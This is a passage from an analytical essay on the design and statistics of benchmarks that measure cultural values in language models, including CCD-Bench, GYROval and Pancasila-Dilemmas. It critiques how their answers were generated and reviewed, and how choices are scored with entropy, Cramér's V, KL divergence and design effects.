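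A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, tagged each answer with a style of handling conflict. The styles come from the Thomas-Kilmann instrument, a questionnaire from the 1970s that distinguishes how firmly people pursue their own concerns from how far they cooperate with others. Suppose that a mayor has to decide what to do about street vendors who block a pavement:

| Style | What the mayor might do |
|---|---|
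| Competing | Enforce the ban on street trading |
| Accommodating | Let the vendors stay |
| Avoiding | Postpone the decision |
| Collaborating | Work with the vendors to open a market nearby |
| Compromising | Allow trading only in the evening |

In 92.3 percent of the questions, the four answers have four different styles, so they offer clearly different ways of dealing with the problem. But the same style can serve different values. One mayor may enforce a rule to protect poor vendors from larger rivals, and another may enforce a rule to clear the vendors away. Both answers use the competing style, but only the first serves social justice. Each question is also labelled with the most relevant Pancasila principle, but the label doesn't identify which answer favours it. If a model chooses to let the vendors stay, the style and principle labels alone cannot show that it ranks social justice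 above public order.

### What the designs make possible

| | CDEval | CCD-Bench | GYROval | Pancasila-Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,953 | 2,182 | 224 | 1,834 |
| Answers per question | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Value system | Hofstede's six dimensions | GLOBE's ten clusters | Two Inglehart–Welzel axes | Indonesia's five state principles |
| Source of the situations | GPT-4 | CDEval | Gemini 2.5 Flash | News articles |
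| Writer of the answers | GPT-4 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |

A choice between two answers is easy to interpret, because the model has preferred one end of a dimension to the other. But neither answer suits a model that would assess pupils partly as individuals and partly as a class. Four answers leave room for a compromise, but they may also let the model avoid the conflict. For example, a new market could serve both vendors and pedestrians, so a mayor who builds one doesn't have to decide whose interests matter more.

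Ten answers represent more cultures, but how often a model picks one cluster's answer depends partly on how many other clusters give similar advice. Suppose four of the ten answers to the school question recommend individual marks. A model that always prefers individual marks will divide its choices among those four clusters. If only one cluster recommended individual marks, the model would always choose that cluster's answer.

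By inventing situations, researchers can create exactly the ones they need. A year of news would be unlikely to supply a good example for each of GYROval's 224 combinations, but news articles contain conflicts that no test designer would have thought of. The two methods are more similar than they seem, because Supryadi and colleagues used real events only for the situations. GPT-4o invented the answers, just as GPT-4 did for CDEval.

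The models that wrote the answers were often also tested on them. CDEval tested GPT-4, GYROval tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pancasila-Dilemmas tested GPT-4o. Rahman and Salam excluded reasoning models such as o3 but tested other models from OpenAI. This overlap may do little harm, because one model wrote all the answers to a given question, so its familiar style shouldn't favour any of them. A more serious worry is that a language model may write more convincing answers for views that were common in its training text. The other answers would then be weaker for every model tested, including those from other companies.

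Whether a benchmark uses a global or a national value system determines the kind of conflict it contains. Hofstede, GLOBE and the Inglehart–Welzel map compare societies, so an answer can represent a group of countries or one end of a scale. The five Pancasila principles belong to one country, and an Indonesian may believe in all of them. Dilemmas between these principles resemble that of Kidder's librarian, who cared about both public safety and confidentiality. Such dilemmas are well suited to testing whether a model's choices match those of Indonesians, but can't show whether the model is closer to Indonesia or Sweden. Pancasila is also an official doctrine, while the other three systems come from surveys, so Indonesians may settle some of these conflicts by values outside Pancasila.

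### Avoiding obvious answers

A dilemma is of little use if one answer is obviously better. MoralChoice uses disagreement among annotators to identify its ambiguous cases. DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts, relies more on how the situations are written, and describes them as having no definitive answers.

In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that the 1,360 situations in DailyDilemmas are still not very ambiguous, because each contains a single conflict, such as personal choice against family responsibility. Real-life situations often involve several values and practical pressures at once.

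Hao and colleagues built 10,000 Chinese questions from 158 value concepts. Language models first listed everyday situations for each concept and the people who might be involved. They then retold each situation from the viewpoint of one person who finds it hard to do what society approves of, and proposed four possible actions, which could include giving in or doing nothing. Human annotators added plausible reasons for acting against widely accepted values and the serious consequences that could follow.

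In one question, a dealer's family has sold highly toxic pesticides for three generations. The chemicals have polluted rivers and poisoned villagers, and the government will ban them within three months. The dealer wants to switch to safer methods, but the farmers think these are slow and expensive, the dealer's father sees the change as a betrayal of the family, and other dealers threaten a boycott.

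The added pressures make the decision difficult, but they don't make every answer equally legitimate. The question is about environmental safety, and the dealer mainly has reasons to neglect it. Hao and colleagues also give the four actions different weights when they score a model. In Kidder's terms, the dealer's choice is closer to a strong temptation than to a conflict between right and right. Adding pressures in this way could improve cultural dilemmas if the writers gave equally good reasons for every answer.

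### Ten answers to a question about one dimension

GPT-4 wrote each CDEval question to separate the two ends of a single dimension, so the question may not also bring ten clusters into conflict. Rahman and Salam chose the questions partly because, they say, CDEval had shown that answers differ between cultural contexts. But Wang and colleagues gave the questions to language models, not to people in different countries. To compare the models with human societies, they used Hofstede's country scores, which come from other questions.

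The question about the travel itinerary shows the difficulty. It concerns uncertainty avoidance, where the clusters range from those that would plan every hour to those that would plan very little. Clusters with similar scores differ only in degree, and two with the same score should give the same answer.

o3 would have to bring in other dimensions to write ten distinct answers. One answer might let the oldest traveller decide, another might leave time to visit relatives, and a third might fit in as many sights as possible. These are all reasonable, but they no longer exclude one another, because a family could follow the grandmother's plan, visit an uncle and still see most of the sights.

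The school question comes closer to a real conflict, because marks for individuals and marks for the whole class are different systems. Even so, the basic positions are only to assess pupils individually, assess them together or combine the two. Ten answers would probably include several variations on each.

Moving from Hofstede's framework to GLOBE's causes another problem, because none of GLOBE's nine dimensions corresponds to indulgence versus restraint, the subject of 502 of CDEval's questions (about one in six). For any of these that remained in CCD-Bench, o3 had to infer a cluster's attitude to leisure from its scores on other dimensions, such as future orientation or assertiveness.

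Many of the questions also give little detail. Rahman and Salam's family question only asks how the model perceives the sharing of responsibilities. Unlike the pesticide dealer's question, it has no named roles, deadline or decision, so any conflict has to come from the answers. The family has to choose if one answer gives the accounts to the eldest child and another gives them to the most capable, but it can follow both an answer that recommends respect for elders and one that recommends planning ahead.

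The average similarity of 0.123 does not show how many of the 2,182 questions contain a real conflict, because compatible answers may use completely different words. A better check would be to show people pairs of answers and ask whether someone could follow both. Rahman and Salam describe the ten answers as equally valid alternatives, but equally valid answers can be compatible. When they are, a model may pick the Nordic answer for its emphasis without rejecting what the other nine recommend.

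## What makes an answer legitimate, and who checks it

Value dilemmas have no answer key because their designers regard every listed answer as legitimate. "Legitimate" could mean that people in some culture commonly give the answer, that they would accept it as reasonable, or that it is ethically defensible. Each claim needs its own evidence, and an answer can meet one standard but not another.

### Common, acceptable and defensible answers

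Imagine a town where most family businesses pass from father to son. The ageing owner of a hardware shop has a daughter, who has managed it for years, and a son, who has shown little interest in it. The owner could do any of these things:

| What the owner does | Is it common there? | Would people there accept it as reasonable? | Is it ethically defensible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the subject and leaves the family to quarrel | Yes | No | No |
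| Sells the shop to its best employee at a fair price | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives it to the son without considering the daughter | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Turns it into a cooperative owned by the staff | No | No | Yes |

People often do things they would not recommend. Many owners put off the decision until it is too late, but few would advise a friend to do the same. GLOBE records this kind of gap across whole societies by scoring practices and values separately.

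Researchers can find out which answers are common by asking people what they would do. To find out which are acceptable, they have to ask about each answer separately, because someone who would sell the family shop may also think it reasonable to keep it. They also have to decide how many people must accept an answer. Almost any answer would qualify if one person were enough, but requiring nine in ten to agree would exclude answers that divide a society, which are often the most interesting ones.

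A survey can't settle whether an answer is defensible. Nine in ten people in the town may approve of passing over the daughter, but she could still fairly complain that nobody considered her. Some moral relativists hold that an action is right if the culture in question approves of it, so for them any acceptable answer is also defensible. Anyone who rejects that view has to give moral reasons for the answer.

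Rahman and Salam use language that fits all three meanings. They call the answers in CCD-Bench "culturally authentic", which suggests that people in the cluster would really give them, and they call the worldviews behind them "equally defensible". Their human reviewers, however, judged acceptability, meaning whether people in the target cluster would view each answer as reasonable. Some answers may barely meet this minimum standard while others meet it easily, so a successful review does not show that the ten answers are equally good.

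In GYROval, "legitimate" means defensible. Didenko and colleagues describe both answers to each question as legitimate courses of action. They don't need to show that any particular culture favours either answer, because each represents one end of a value axis, not the people of a region.

Pancasila-Dilemmas combines two meanings of legitimacy. Supryadi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to avoid answers that were clearly right or wrong, which concerns defensibility. They then asked Indonesians to choose between the answers, which gives some evidence of how common each choice is. The test is supposed to have no correct answer, but both versions of the prompt end by telling the model, in Indonesian, to reply with the letter of the "correct" choice, so a model that follows the prompt literally will look for a right answer.

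### What the reviewers checked

In CCD-Bench, a human annotator reviewed every set of ten answers. The annotator checked that people in the target cluster would view each answer as reasonable, that the answer did not name the cluster, and that it differed in meaning from the other nine. If an answer failed, a new one replaced it, with at most two attempts. Rahman and Salam removed none of the 2,182 dilemmas at this stage.

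It is surprising that the human review eliminated nothing. The earlier check for repeated wording was narrower and also allowed two attempts, yet 22 questions still failed it. Perhaps the remaining answers were all good or easy to repair, or perhaps the review was lenient. Rahman and Salam do not report how many answers the annotators sent back, which would help distinguish these explanations. They also do not say where the annotators came from or how often two people would have reached the same verdict.

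The annotators' backgrounds matter because judging one set from experience would require knowing what people find reasonable in Finland, Zambia, Mexico, Iran and six other parts of the world. For most of the 21,820 answers, an annotator probably had to rely on general impressions of a region. Judging whether an answer names a cluster is much easier, although an answer can also reveal its origin indirectly, for example by mentioning a village chief.

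The published materials for GYROval omit the criteria its three expert reviewers used, how often they agreed, and the size of the first batch. Without the batch size, readers cannot calculate how strict the experts were. Agreement figures would show whether the experts had a shared idea of a legitimate answer. If they often disagreed, the final set depends heavily on who made the final decisions. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and contrast their review with CulturalBench, where five local annotators answered each question. No human participants have answered the GYROval items, so nobody knows whether people would find both options reasonable.

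The review of Pancasila-Dilemmas is better documented. The two native proofreaders were doctoral students in management and education. They checked five things:

- whether the question had the right Pancasila label;
- whether the text was logical, clear and grammatical;
- whether the scenario was neutral and anonymous;
- whether the question was easy to understand and addressed the central conflict;
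- whether the answers were plausible, distinct and relevant.

Supryadi and colleagues' proofreaders rejected 241 of the 2,075 questions. Unlike the CCD-Bench figures, this shows that a question could fail the review. However, only one of the five criteria concerns the answers. The proofreaders had to explain every rejection, but Supryadi and colleagues do not report how many questions failed because of implausible answers. They also give no figures for agreement between the proofreaders.

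Plausibility is a weaker requirement than acceptability. The owner of the hardware shop could plausibly avoid the subject, but few people would call that reasonable. The two proofreaders, both doctoral students, also come from a large and varied country. The 185 people who later answered the questions came from eight regions and 17 ethnic groups, and included farmers, students and medical workers. Some of them might judge an answer quite differently from the proofreaders.

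The respondents' choices can't replace a review of legitimacy, because only five people answered each question. If one in ten Indonesians favours an answer, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five will pick it. A lack of votes is therefore weak evidence against an answer. The respondents also picked only their favourite, so their choices don't show which other answers they would have accepted.

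### Stereotypes and averages

o3 wrote the answers in CCD-Bench from the average scores of each cluster, so some of them may be stereotypes. Suppose that a cluster scores high on power distance and in-group collectivism, and the question is how a young person should choose a career. o3 might answer, "Let your father decide." If most families in that cluster actually discuss the matter and leave the final choice to the young person, this answer exaggerates a real tendency. A model that rejects it might happily have chosen "Talk it over with your parents before you decide". The result would look like a rejection of the region's values when the model had only rejected a caricature.

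Rahman and Salam removed the clusters' names from the scores, which should have made o3 less likely to use clichés about a particular region. But this also gave o3 less to work with, and exaggerating an answer is an easy way to make it fit a high score. Their other precaution was human review. A reviewer from the cluster could recognize a caricature, but an outsider might approve it because it is what outsiders expect.

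In their survey of earlier work, Didenko and colleagues describe two other projects that show why it is useful to test such answers on people. Value Portrait, a 2025 benchmark based partly on Schwartz's values, found that attempts to generate answers expressing a chosen value succeeded only 11.25 percent of the time. It then had GPT-4o write answers without aiming at any value, and used responses from 681 people to work out which values the answers expressed. It linked an answer to a value only if people who scored higher on that value were more likely to say that the answer resembled their own thinking.

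The other project, by Dang, Kieu and Masud, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 600 scenarios about ten values from the World Values Survey. Three annotators checked 300 of the scenarios, and 65 people took part in a test of whether the scenarios measured the intended values. The results were statistically significant for only six of the ten values. A test with so few people could easily miss a weak relationship, so the scenarios for the other four values may not be faulty. Still, careful review by annotators doesn't guarantee that an answer expresses the intended value.

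o3 had a harder task, because it had to express a whole profile of nine scores in one sentence. Rahman and Salam did not ask people from the clusters to choose between the answers. It is therefore unknown whether people in Nordic countries prefer the Nordic answers, or whether people in the Middle East prefer the ones written for them.

An accurate average can still hide a lot of disagreement. GLOBE's ten clusters contain about six societies each, and its Southern Asia cluster includes India, Iran, Thailand, the Philippines and Indonesia. Even within Indonesia, the people who answered Pancasila-Dilemmas often disagreed with one another.

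This variety does not make the answers illegitimate, because an answer can be acceptable to many people in Southern Asia without representing all of them. But it does make the cluster's label less informative. A model that rejects a Southern Asian answer that is based on deference to elders may agree with millions of people in Manila or Tehran. If a model rarely picks a cluster's answers, it is avoiding the kind of advice that o3 derived from the cluster's average scores, and most people there may or may not give that advice.

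The average of a society's values sometimes describes almost nobody in it. When discussing their earlier work on Hofstede's dimensions, Didenko and colleagues refer to Alexander Auzan's view that several cultural cores coexist in Russian society. Suppose half of a society wants companies to pay bonuses to individuals and the other half wants them to reward whole teams. A writer who relied on the average might recommend a mixture of the two, which neither half wants.

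GYROval largely avoids this difficulty because its answers represent the ends of an axis. Didenko and colleagues also decline to place models on a map of countries, and say that the scores do not describe the cultures of the places where the models were built.

### Better advice or different values

A model may also choose an answer because it is better advice. For example, suppose that an employee keeps arriving late and the manager has to decide what to do. Here are two possible answers:

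- "Ask the employee privately what is causing the delays, and agree on a start time that works for you both."
- "Remind the team that punctuality shows respect for senior staff."

The first answer is more egalitarian, but it also deals with the person concerned and tries to find the cause. A model could prefer it for those reasons alone. A fairer hierarchical alternative would be "Have the department head speak to the employee privately, find out the cause and set a firm start time". If the model still chose the egalitarian answer, that would be much better evidence that it prefers equality.

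The same problem affects CCD-Bench, where models choose the Nordic answers most often, possibly because o3 wrote better advice for that cluster. Each answer is a single sentence, so none should benefit from a much longer explanation, but one sentence can still be more specific or practical than another. Rahman and Salam measured how much wording the answers share, but do not report whether the answers for some clusters are longer, clearer or more detailed.

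Judgments about good advice depend partly on cultural values, which makes quality harder to measure. For example, someone may prefer asking the employee for an explanation partly because they already think employees should have a say. But people who disagree about hierarchy can often agree that an answer is vague, ignores the question or couldn't work in practice. If one cluster's answers have more of these faults, models will choose them less often, whatever values the models favour.

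GYROval shows how small differences in wording can line up with differences in values. Didenko and colleagues compared the first and second options across the whole benchmark:

| Average per option | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 67.59 | 73.37 |
| Hedging markers | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Words of obligation | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The first and second options show statistically significant differences in length and hedging (the use of softening expressions such as "perhaps"), but not in words of obligation, such as "must". The differences in length and hedging matter because the secular or emancipative option usually comes second, so they do not balance out across kinds of value.

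The extra length is only about one short word. The hedging could matter more, since a cautious answer allows for exceptions and may therefore be better advice when the question gives little detail. A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible effect. Assume that no option contains more than one hedging marker, and that a model always picks the hedged option, choosing at random when both or neither are hedged. It would pick the second option with a probability of

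0.5 + (0.40 − 0.22) / 2 = 0.59

This model has no preference between religious and secular values, or between obedience and autonomy, but it would appear to lean slightly towards the secular and emancipative side. The models in GYROval chose that side 55 to 84 percent of the time, so this kind of hedging could explain the lowest scores but not the highest.

Swapping the order of the two options would not remove the effect of length and hedging, because each option keeps its wording. Didenko and colleagues plan to repeat the test on some models with both orders, which can reveal a preference for the first or second position. To test for a preference for cautious wording, they would have to edit the options, for example by adding a similar qualification to both.

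### A check with raters from several cultures

Researchers could separate quality from culture by asking people from several clusters to rate the same answers. The raters should not know which cluster an answer was written for or which answers models prefer. They would see each answer on its own, in their own language, and rate from 1 to 7 how reasonable it is as advice. They could rate separately whether it is clear and practical.

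Suppose that raters in Sweden and South Korea judge the two original answers about the late employee. Here are two possible sets of results:

| | Swedish rating of the private talk | Swedish rating of the team reminder | Korean rating of the private talk | Korean rating of the team reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The private talk is better advice | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| The answers suit different cultures | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

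For each answer, researchers can calculate

quality = (home rating + away rating) / 2

cultural fit = home rating − away rating

where the home rating comes from the culture the answer was written for. Assume that the private talk was written for Sweden and the reminder for South Korea. In the first set of results, the private talk has a quality of 6 and the reminder has a quality of 4. The cultural fit is 0 for both answers, because the two groups give each answer the same rating.

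In the second set, both answers have a quality of 5 and a cultural fit of 2, because each group prefers the answer written for it.

With more than two cultures, the quality score should give each culture equal weight. Otherwise, the group with the most raters would largely determine what counts as good advice. Researchers could use this score to compare only answers of similar quality. If models still picked the Nordic answers more often, better advice would be a much less likely reason. The cultural fit scores would also help identify stereotypes. If people rate an answer written for their own culture lower than outsiders do, the answer may rely on a stereotype.

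Such a study would be manageable. Fifty dilemmas from CCD-Bench have 500 answers, so five raters from each of four clusters would produce 10,000 ratings. Supryadi and colleagues collected 9,170 choices for Pancasila-Dilemmas, paying each participant 15 yuan, or about two dollars, for a set of 50 questions. Raters in some countries would cost much more, and translation would add to the expense.

Recruiting raters would be harder, because people who take online surveys are often younger and better educated than their neighbours. Raters in Stockholm and Seoul might therefore agree partly because they lead similar lives, and an answer that suits them all could seem like better advice everywhere. To reduce this risk, researchers would need raters of different ages, occupations and education levels within each country.

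They could also vary quality directly by writing a strong and a weak version of each answer. The strong hierarchical answer about the late employee would have the department head find out why, and the weak one would only remind the team about respect. A model that chooses mainly on quality would pick the strong version whichever values it expressed, while a model with a firm preference for equality would sometimes pick a weak egalitarian answer over a strong hierarchical one.

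## How choices are turned into scores

A model that completes CCD-Bench produces a list of up to 2,182 choices, each for one cluster's answer. Researchers summarize such lists with a few statistics, which measure quite different things. Some are easy to misread.

### Selection share and pole share

Researchers calculate a cluster's selection share from the valid choices only:

selection share = choices for the cluster / all valid choices

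A score can also combine choices from several models. The 17 models in CCD-Bench made 36,977 valid choices, of which 2,086 (5.6 percent) were for Eastern European answers.

A model that picked at random would rarely give a cluster exactly 10 percent of its choices. For one model and 2,182 dilemmas, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 2,182), or 0.64 percentage points, so a cluster's share would fall between 8.7 and 11.3 percent about 95 times in 100. A share outside that range is unlikely to be due to chance.

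The ten shares must add up to 100 percent, so a high share for one cluster lowers the others. Nordic answers average 20.2 percent. If the other nine clusters split the rest equally, each gets 8.9 percent. That is below the chance rate, but models may not be avoiding any of those clusters in particular.

In two-answer tests, researchers use the pole share, the proportion of choices that fall on one named end of a value dimension. GYROval counts the secular end of one axis and the emancipative end of the other. It repeats each dilemma many times, so Didenko and colleagues first calculate a proportion for each dilemma and then average these proportions:

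pole share = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Suppose a model always picks the emancipative answer in 70 of an axis's 112 dilemmas, picks it half the time in 2, and never picks it in the other 40. Its pole share is (70 + 1) / 112 = 0.63. Random picking would give about 0.5.

CDEval, where this score originated, asks every question in six forms, combining three question styles with two answer orders. Wang and colleagues noticed that some models tended to say "yes" in one style whichever answer came first, so they calculate a weighted average of the six results. The weights differ from model to model, as Didenko and colleagues point out, so a difference between two models' scores may partly reflect how the question forms were weighted.

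A model whose pole share averages near the middle may not be moderate, because an average can hide firm leanings in opposite directions. In CDEval, GPT-4 averaged 0.40 for high uncertainty avoidance, but scored 0.27 on family questions and 0.59 on wellness questions. In an earlier study, Didenko and colleagues found that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat gave individualist answers in some situations and collectivist answers in others.

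### Entropy

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its choices over the clusters. It is zero if the model always picks the same cluster and reaches its maximum if the model picks all of them equally often. The formula is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is a cluster's selection share and the sum runs over all ten clusters. The unit is the bit, which is the entropy of a fair coin toss. With ten clusters, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits.

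Here is the calculation for the average shares in CCD-Bench, with the last four clusters treated as equal:

| Cluster | Share (p) | −p log₂ p |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 0.202 | 0.466 |
| Germanic Europe | 0.124 | 0.373 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.115 | 0.359 |
| Anglo | 0.113 | 0.355 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.058 | 0.238 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.056 | 0.233 |
| Each of the other four | 0.083 | 0.298 |
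| All ten clusters | 1.000 | 3.22 |

The entropy of 3.22 bits is 97 percent of the maximum, about what 9.3 equally popular clusters would produce (2^3.22). Yet the models pick Nordic answers twice as often as chance and 3.6 times as often as Eastern European ones. Entropy can be high despite a clear favourite because it depends on the shares of all ten clusters. Even a model that picked one cluster 40 percent of the time and divided the rest equally would have an entropy of 2.87 bits.

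Rahman and Salam also use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With ten clusters, it ranges from 0, when all shares are equal, to 0.9, when one cluster gets everything. The shares in the table give a coefficient of 0.20.

Averaging choices across models can also make them look more evenly spread than they are within each model. If one model always picked Nordic answers and another always picked Anglo answers, each would have an entropy of zero, but their average distribution would have an entropy of one bit. The 3.22 bits are therefore an upper limit on the average entropy of the individual models.

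Entropy would stay the same if the Nordic and Eastern European shares changed places, so it cannot show which culture a model favours. High entropy also doesn't show that a model considers many cultures carefully, since random choices would produce close to the maximum entropy.

### Cramér's V

Researchers use Cramér's V to measure how far a set of counts departs from what they would expect if some factor made no difference. In CCD-Bench, the factor is either an answer's position in the list or the topic of the dilemma. V runs from 0 for no difference to 1 for the largest possible one. The calculation starts with chi-square, which compares each observed count O with its expected count E:

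χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

V = √(χ² / (N × m))

N is the number of choices. For a single list of positions, m is one less than the number of positions. For a table, m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 choices among ten positions. Without a position effect, each position should get about 100 choices. If the first gets 200 and each of the others gets about 89, chi-square is 111 and V is √(111 / 9,000), or 0.11. With ten times as many choices in the same proportions, chi-square would be ten times as large, but V would stay the same.

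Rahman and Salam call V negligible below 0.10 and small below 0.30. These labels are misleading here. In the example, the model picks the first position twice as often as it should, yet V barely reaches "small". Comparing the selection shares in the entropy table with equal shares gives a V of 0.13, so the benchmark's main finding would also count as small.

The usual thresholds for V of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 suit tables where one factor has only two categories. *Cancer prevention and interception studies registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* checks this condition before applying them. *Toward the automation of family semantic grids*, a study of psychotherapy, adapts them to the size of each table, which amounts to dividing them by √m. For ten positions, the adapted thresholds are 0.033, 0.10 and 0.167. By these thresholds, the position effects in CCD-Bench (V from 0.051 to 0.088) are small but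 not negligible.

The V for the effect of topic has a different problem. Rahman and Salam combined the models' choices in a table of seven topics by ten clusters and report a chi-square of 256.7 and a V of 0.12. Here m is 6. If the table contains all 36,977 choices, then

V = √(256.7 / (36,977 × 6)) = 0.034

The reported value is more than three times as high. If the table counted only one choice per dilemma, or 2,182 in total, V would be 0.140. A standard correction for small samples would lower this to just under 0.125, which rounds to 0.12. The table may therefore contain something like the most popular answer to each dilemma, but Rahman and Salam do not state how many choices it includes.

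The chi-square also looks too low for all 36,977 choices. The Nordic share ranges from 15.6 percent for lifestyle to 23.9 percent for family. If the seven topics were of equal size, these differences would contribute about 155 to chi-square. The Germanic and Sub-Saharan African shares, which vary between topics by a standard deviation of about three points, would add roughly 480. These three clusters alone would bring V to about 0.05, so 0.034 is probably too low for the full set of choices. The 0.12 figure may describe a different set.

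### Divergence between two models

To compare two models' selection shares, Rahman and Salam use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how poorly one model's shares would serve as a prediction of the other's. The result depends on which model does the predicting, so they calculate it both ways and take the average, which makes it symmetrised:

D = ½ Σ [P ln(P/Q) + Q ln(Q/P)]

P and Q are the two models' shares for a given cluster, and ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero if all the shares match and has no upper limit.

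For example, suppose two models have the same shares for eight clusters. One picks Nordic answers 20 percent of the time and Anglo answers 10 percent, while the other does the reverse. The Nordic and Anglo terms each contribute 0.1 × ln 2, so D, which is half their sum, is 0.069. If the two shares were 11 and 9 percent, D would be only 0.004.

Small values of D can arise by chance, because two models with identical preferences would still produce slightly different shares if they answered independently. With ten clusters and 2,182 dilemmas, D between two such models would average about 9 / 2,182, or 0.004. The D of 0.0033 between two of Meta's Llama models is therefore no larger than chance could produce, while the D of 0.0398 between two of Anthropic's Claude models is about ten times that average.

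The formula is undefined if a model never picks a cluster, because it would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero. Rahman and Salam avoid this by adding 10⁻¹⁰ to the shares. But if one model never picked a cluster that another picked 1 percent of the time, that cluster alone would add about 0.09 to D, more than the Nordic and Anglo reversal. This probably did not affect their results, since every model picked even the unpopular Eastern European answers at least 2.7 percent of the time.

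Two models can have a divergence of zero and still disagree on many dilemmas. One might pick Nordic answers about families and Anglo answers about work, while the other does the opposite. Researchers can detect this only by comparing the models' choices on each dilemma. Didenko and colleagues did so and found that Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 dilemmas for which both had valid results, so their panel of 20 models contained only 19 distinct patterns of choices.

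### Counting dimensions in rationales

In CCD-Bench, models also justify each choice, and Rahman and Salam record which of GLOBE's nine dimensions each rationale cites. The multi-dimension rate is the proportion of rationales that cite two or more:

R = (rationales citing at least two dimensions) / (all rationales)

The rate is 87.9 percent, or about 32,600 of 37,092 rationales. This doesn't mean the models usually weighed conflicting values. For example, the rationale "Careful planning will help the team reach its goals" cites both future orientation and performance orientation, which seldom conflict. The models were also explicitly invited to refer to the dimensions, so a high rate is not very surprising.

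Models that cite more dimensions don't tend to pick a wider range of clusters either. Across the 17 models, the correlation between the multi-dimension rate and entropy is −0.22, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

Rahman and Salam also calculate how often rationales cite each dimension and compare the results with a chance rate of one in nine, or 11 percent. That rate would be correct if each rationale cited exactly one dimension at random. A rationale that cites two dimensions at random has a two-in-nine chance of including any particular one.

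If 87.9 percent of rationales cite at least two dimensions and the rest cite one, the average is at least 0.879 × 2 + 0.121 × 1 = 1.88 dimensions. The chance rate is then at least 1.88 / 9, or 21 percent. The correction changes the comparison considerably:

| Dimension | Rationales that cite it | Compared with 11 percent | Compared with 21 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group collectivism | 38.2% | 3.4 times | 1.8 times |
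| Institutional collectivism | 33.5% | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Gender egalitarianism | 5.7% | 0.5 times | 0.3 times |
| Assertiveness | 5.2% | 0.5 times | 0.2 times |

The popular dimensions look less exceptional and the neglected ones even more neglected. If rationales cited three dimensions on average, the chance rate would be 33 percent, and institutional collectivism would be no more common than expected by chance.

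The CCD-Bench abstract gives a different figure for gender egalitarianism and assertiveness, under 3 percent each. This is each dimension's share of all appearances in pairs of dimensions, not the percentage of rationales that cite it. The nine dimensions' shares add up to 100 percent, so the right chance rate for each share is one in nine.

Even a corrected chance rate is only a rough guide, because the subjects of a model's rationales aren't random. A rationale for helping one's parents, for example, would naturally cite in-group collectivism. A better baseline would be how often each dimension is relevant to the available answers.

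### Why the dilemma is the unit of evidence

Asking a model the same question 30 times measures only how consistently it answers that question. If it advises an employee to object to a plan every time, its advice to a daughter who wants to leave the family business is still unknown.

GYROval puts each dilemma to most models 30 times and to three of them 50 times. The main test uses a temperature of 0, a setting at which a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so repeated answers rarely differ. To work out how much information they contain, Didenko and colleagues use the design effect:

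design effect = 1 + ρ(k − 1)

effective sample size = number of responses / design effect

Here k is the number of runs per dilemma, and ρ measures how closely answers to the same dilemma resemble one another. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different dilemmas, and 1 if they are identical. The median ρ in GYROval is 0.985. With 30 runs, the design effect is 1 + 0.985 × 29 = 29.6, so 6,750 responses carry about as much information as 228 independent ones. Each of the 20 models gave between 6,338 and 11,200 usable responses, equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent ones.

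Treating repeated responses to the same dilemma as independent makes a score look much more precise than it is. Suppose a model picks the emancipative answer in 65 percent of its 3,360 responses to the 112 dilemmas on that axis. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.6 percentage points if researchers treat all the responses as independent, but 8.8 points if they count each dilemma once. Even the wider margin relies on an approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

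The choice of unit of analysis can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Didenko and colleagues compared the English and Russian results of 11 models on both axes, making 22 comparisons. Eleven differences were significant after a correction for multiple comparisons when they treated responses as independent, but none were when they treated dilemmas as the unit.

Repeated runs are still useful for a model that wavers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources of uncertainty in an average score:

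variance = (B + W/K) / n

B is the variation between questions, W is the average variation between repeated answers to the same question, K is the number of runs and n is the number of questions. More runs reduce only W/K. In Miller's example, a model's probability of giving the counted answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Compared with one run, two runs reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. In GYROval, W is close to zero, so the extra runs make almost no difference.

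On many tests of ability, W matters more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers usually adds more uncertainty than the selection of questions does. Averaging several runs can therefore make those comparisons much more precise. If a model hardly ever changes its answer, researchers need more dilemmas instead. Didenko and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.03 would typically take about 1,000 dilemmas, more than four times as many as GYROval has.

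The same reasoning applies when different models answer the same dilemma. If one Nordic answer in CCD-Bench is unusually well written, all 17 models may pick it for that reason, which would add 17 Nordic choices to the total. The 36,977 pooled choices are therefore not independent pieces of evidence about models' preferences.

Even separate questions may be closely related. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled when he accounted for the relationship between questions. Because CDEval's questions came from GPT-4 in batches, some CCD-Bench dilemmas may also be variations on one another.

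When two models answer the same dilemmas, researchers can learn more by comparing the models' choices on each dilemma than by comparing only their totals. Suppose one model picks the emancipative answer in 73 of 112 dilemmas and another picks it in 79, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. If the models disagree on only six dilemmas, all in the same direction, the standard error of the difference is 2.1 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If they disagree on 26 dilemmas, 16 in one direction and 10 in the other, the difference is still 5.4 points, but the standard error rises to 4.5 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

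## Which cultural answers models prefer

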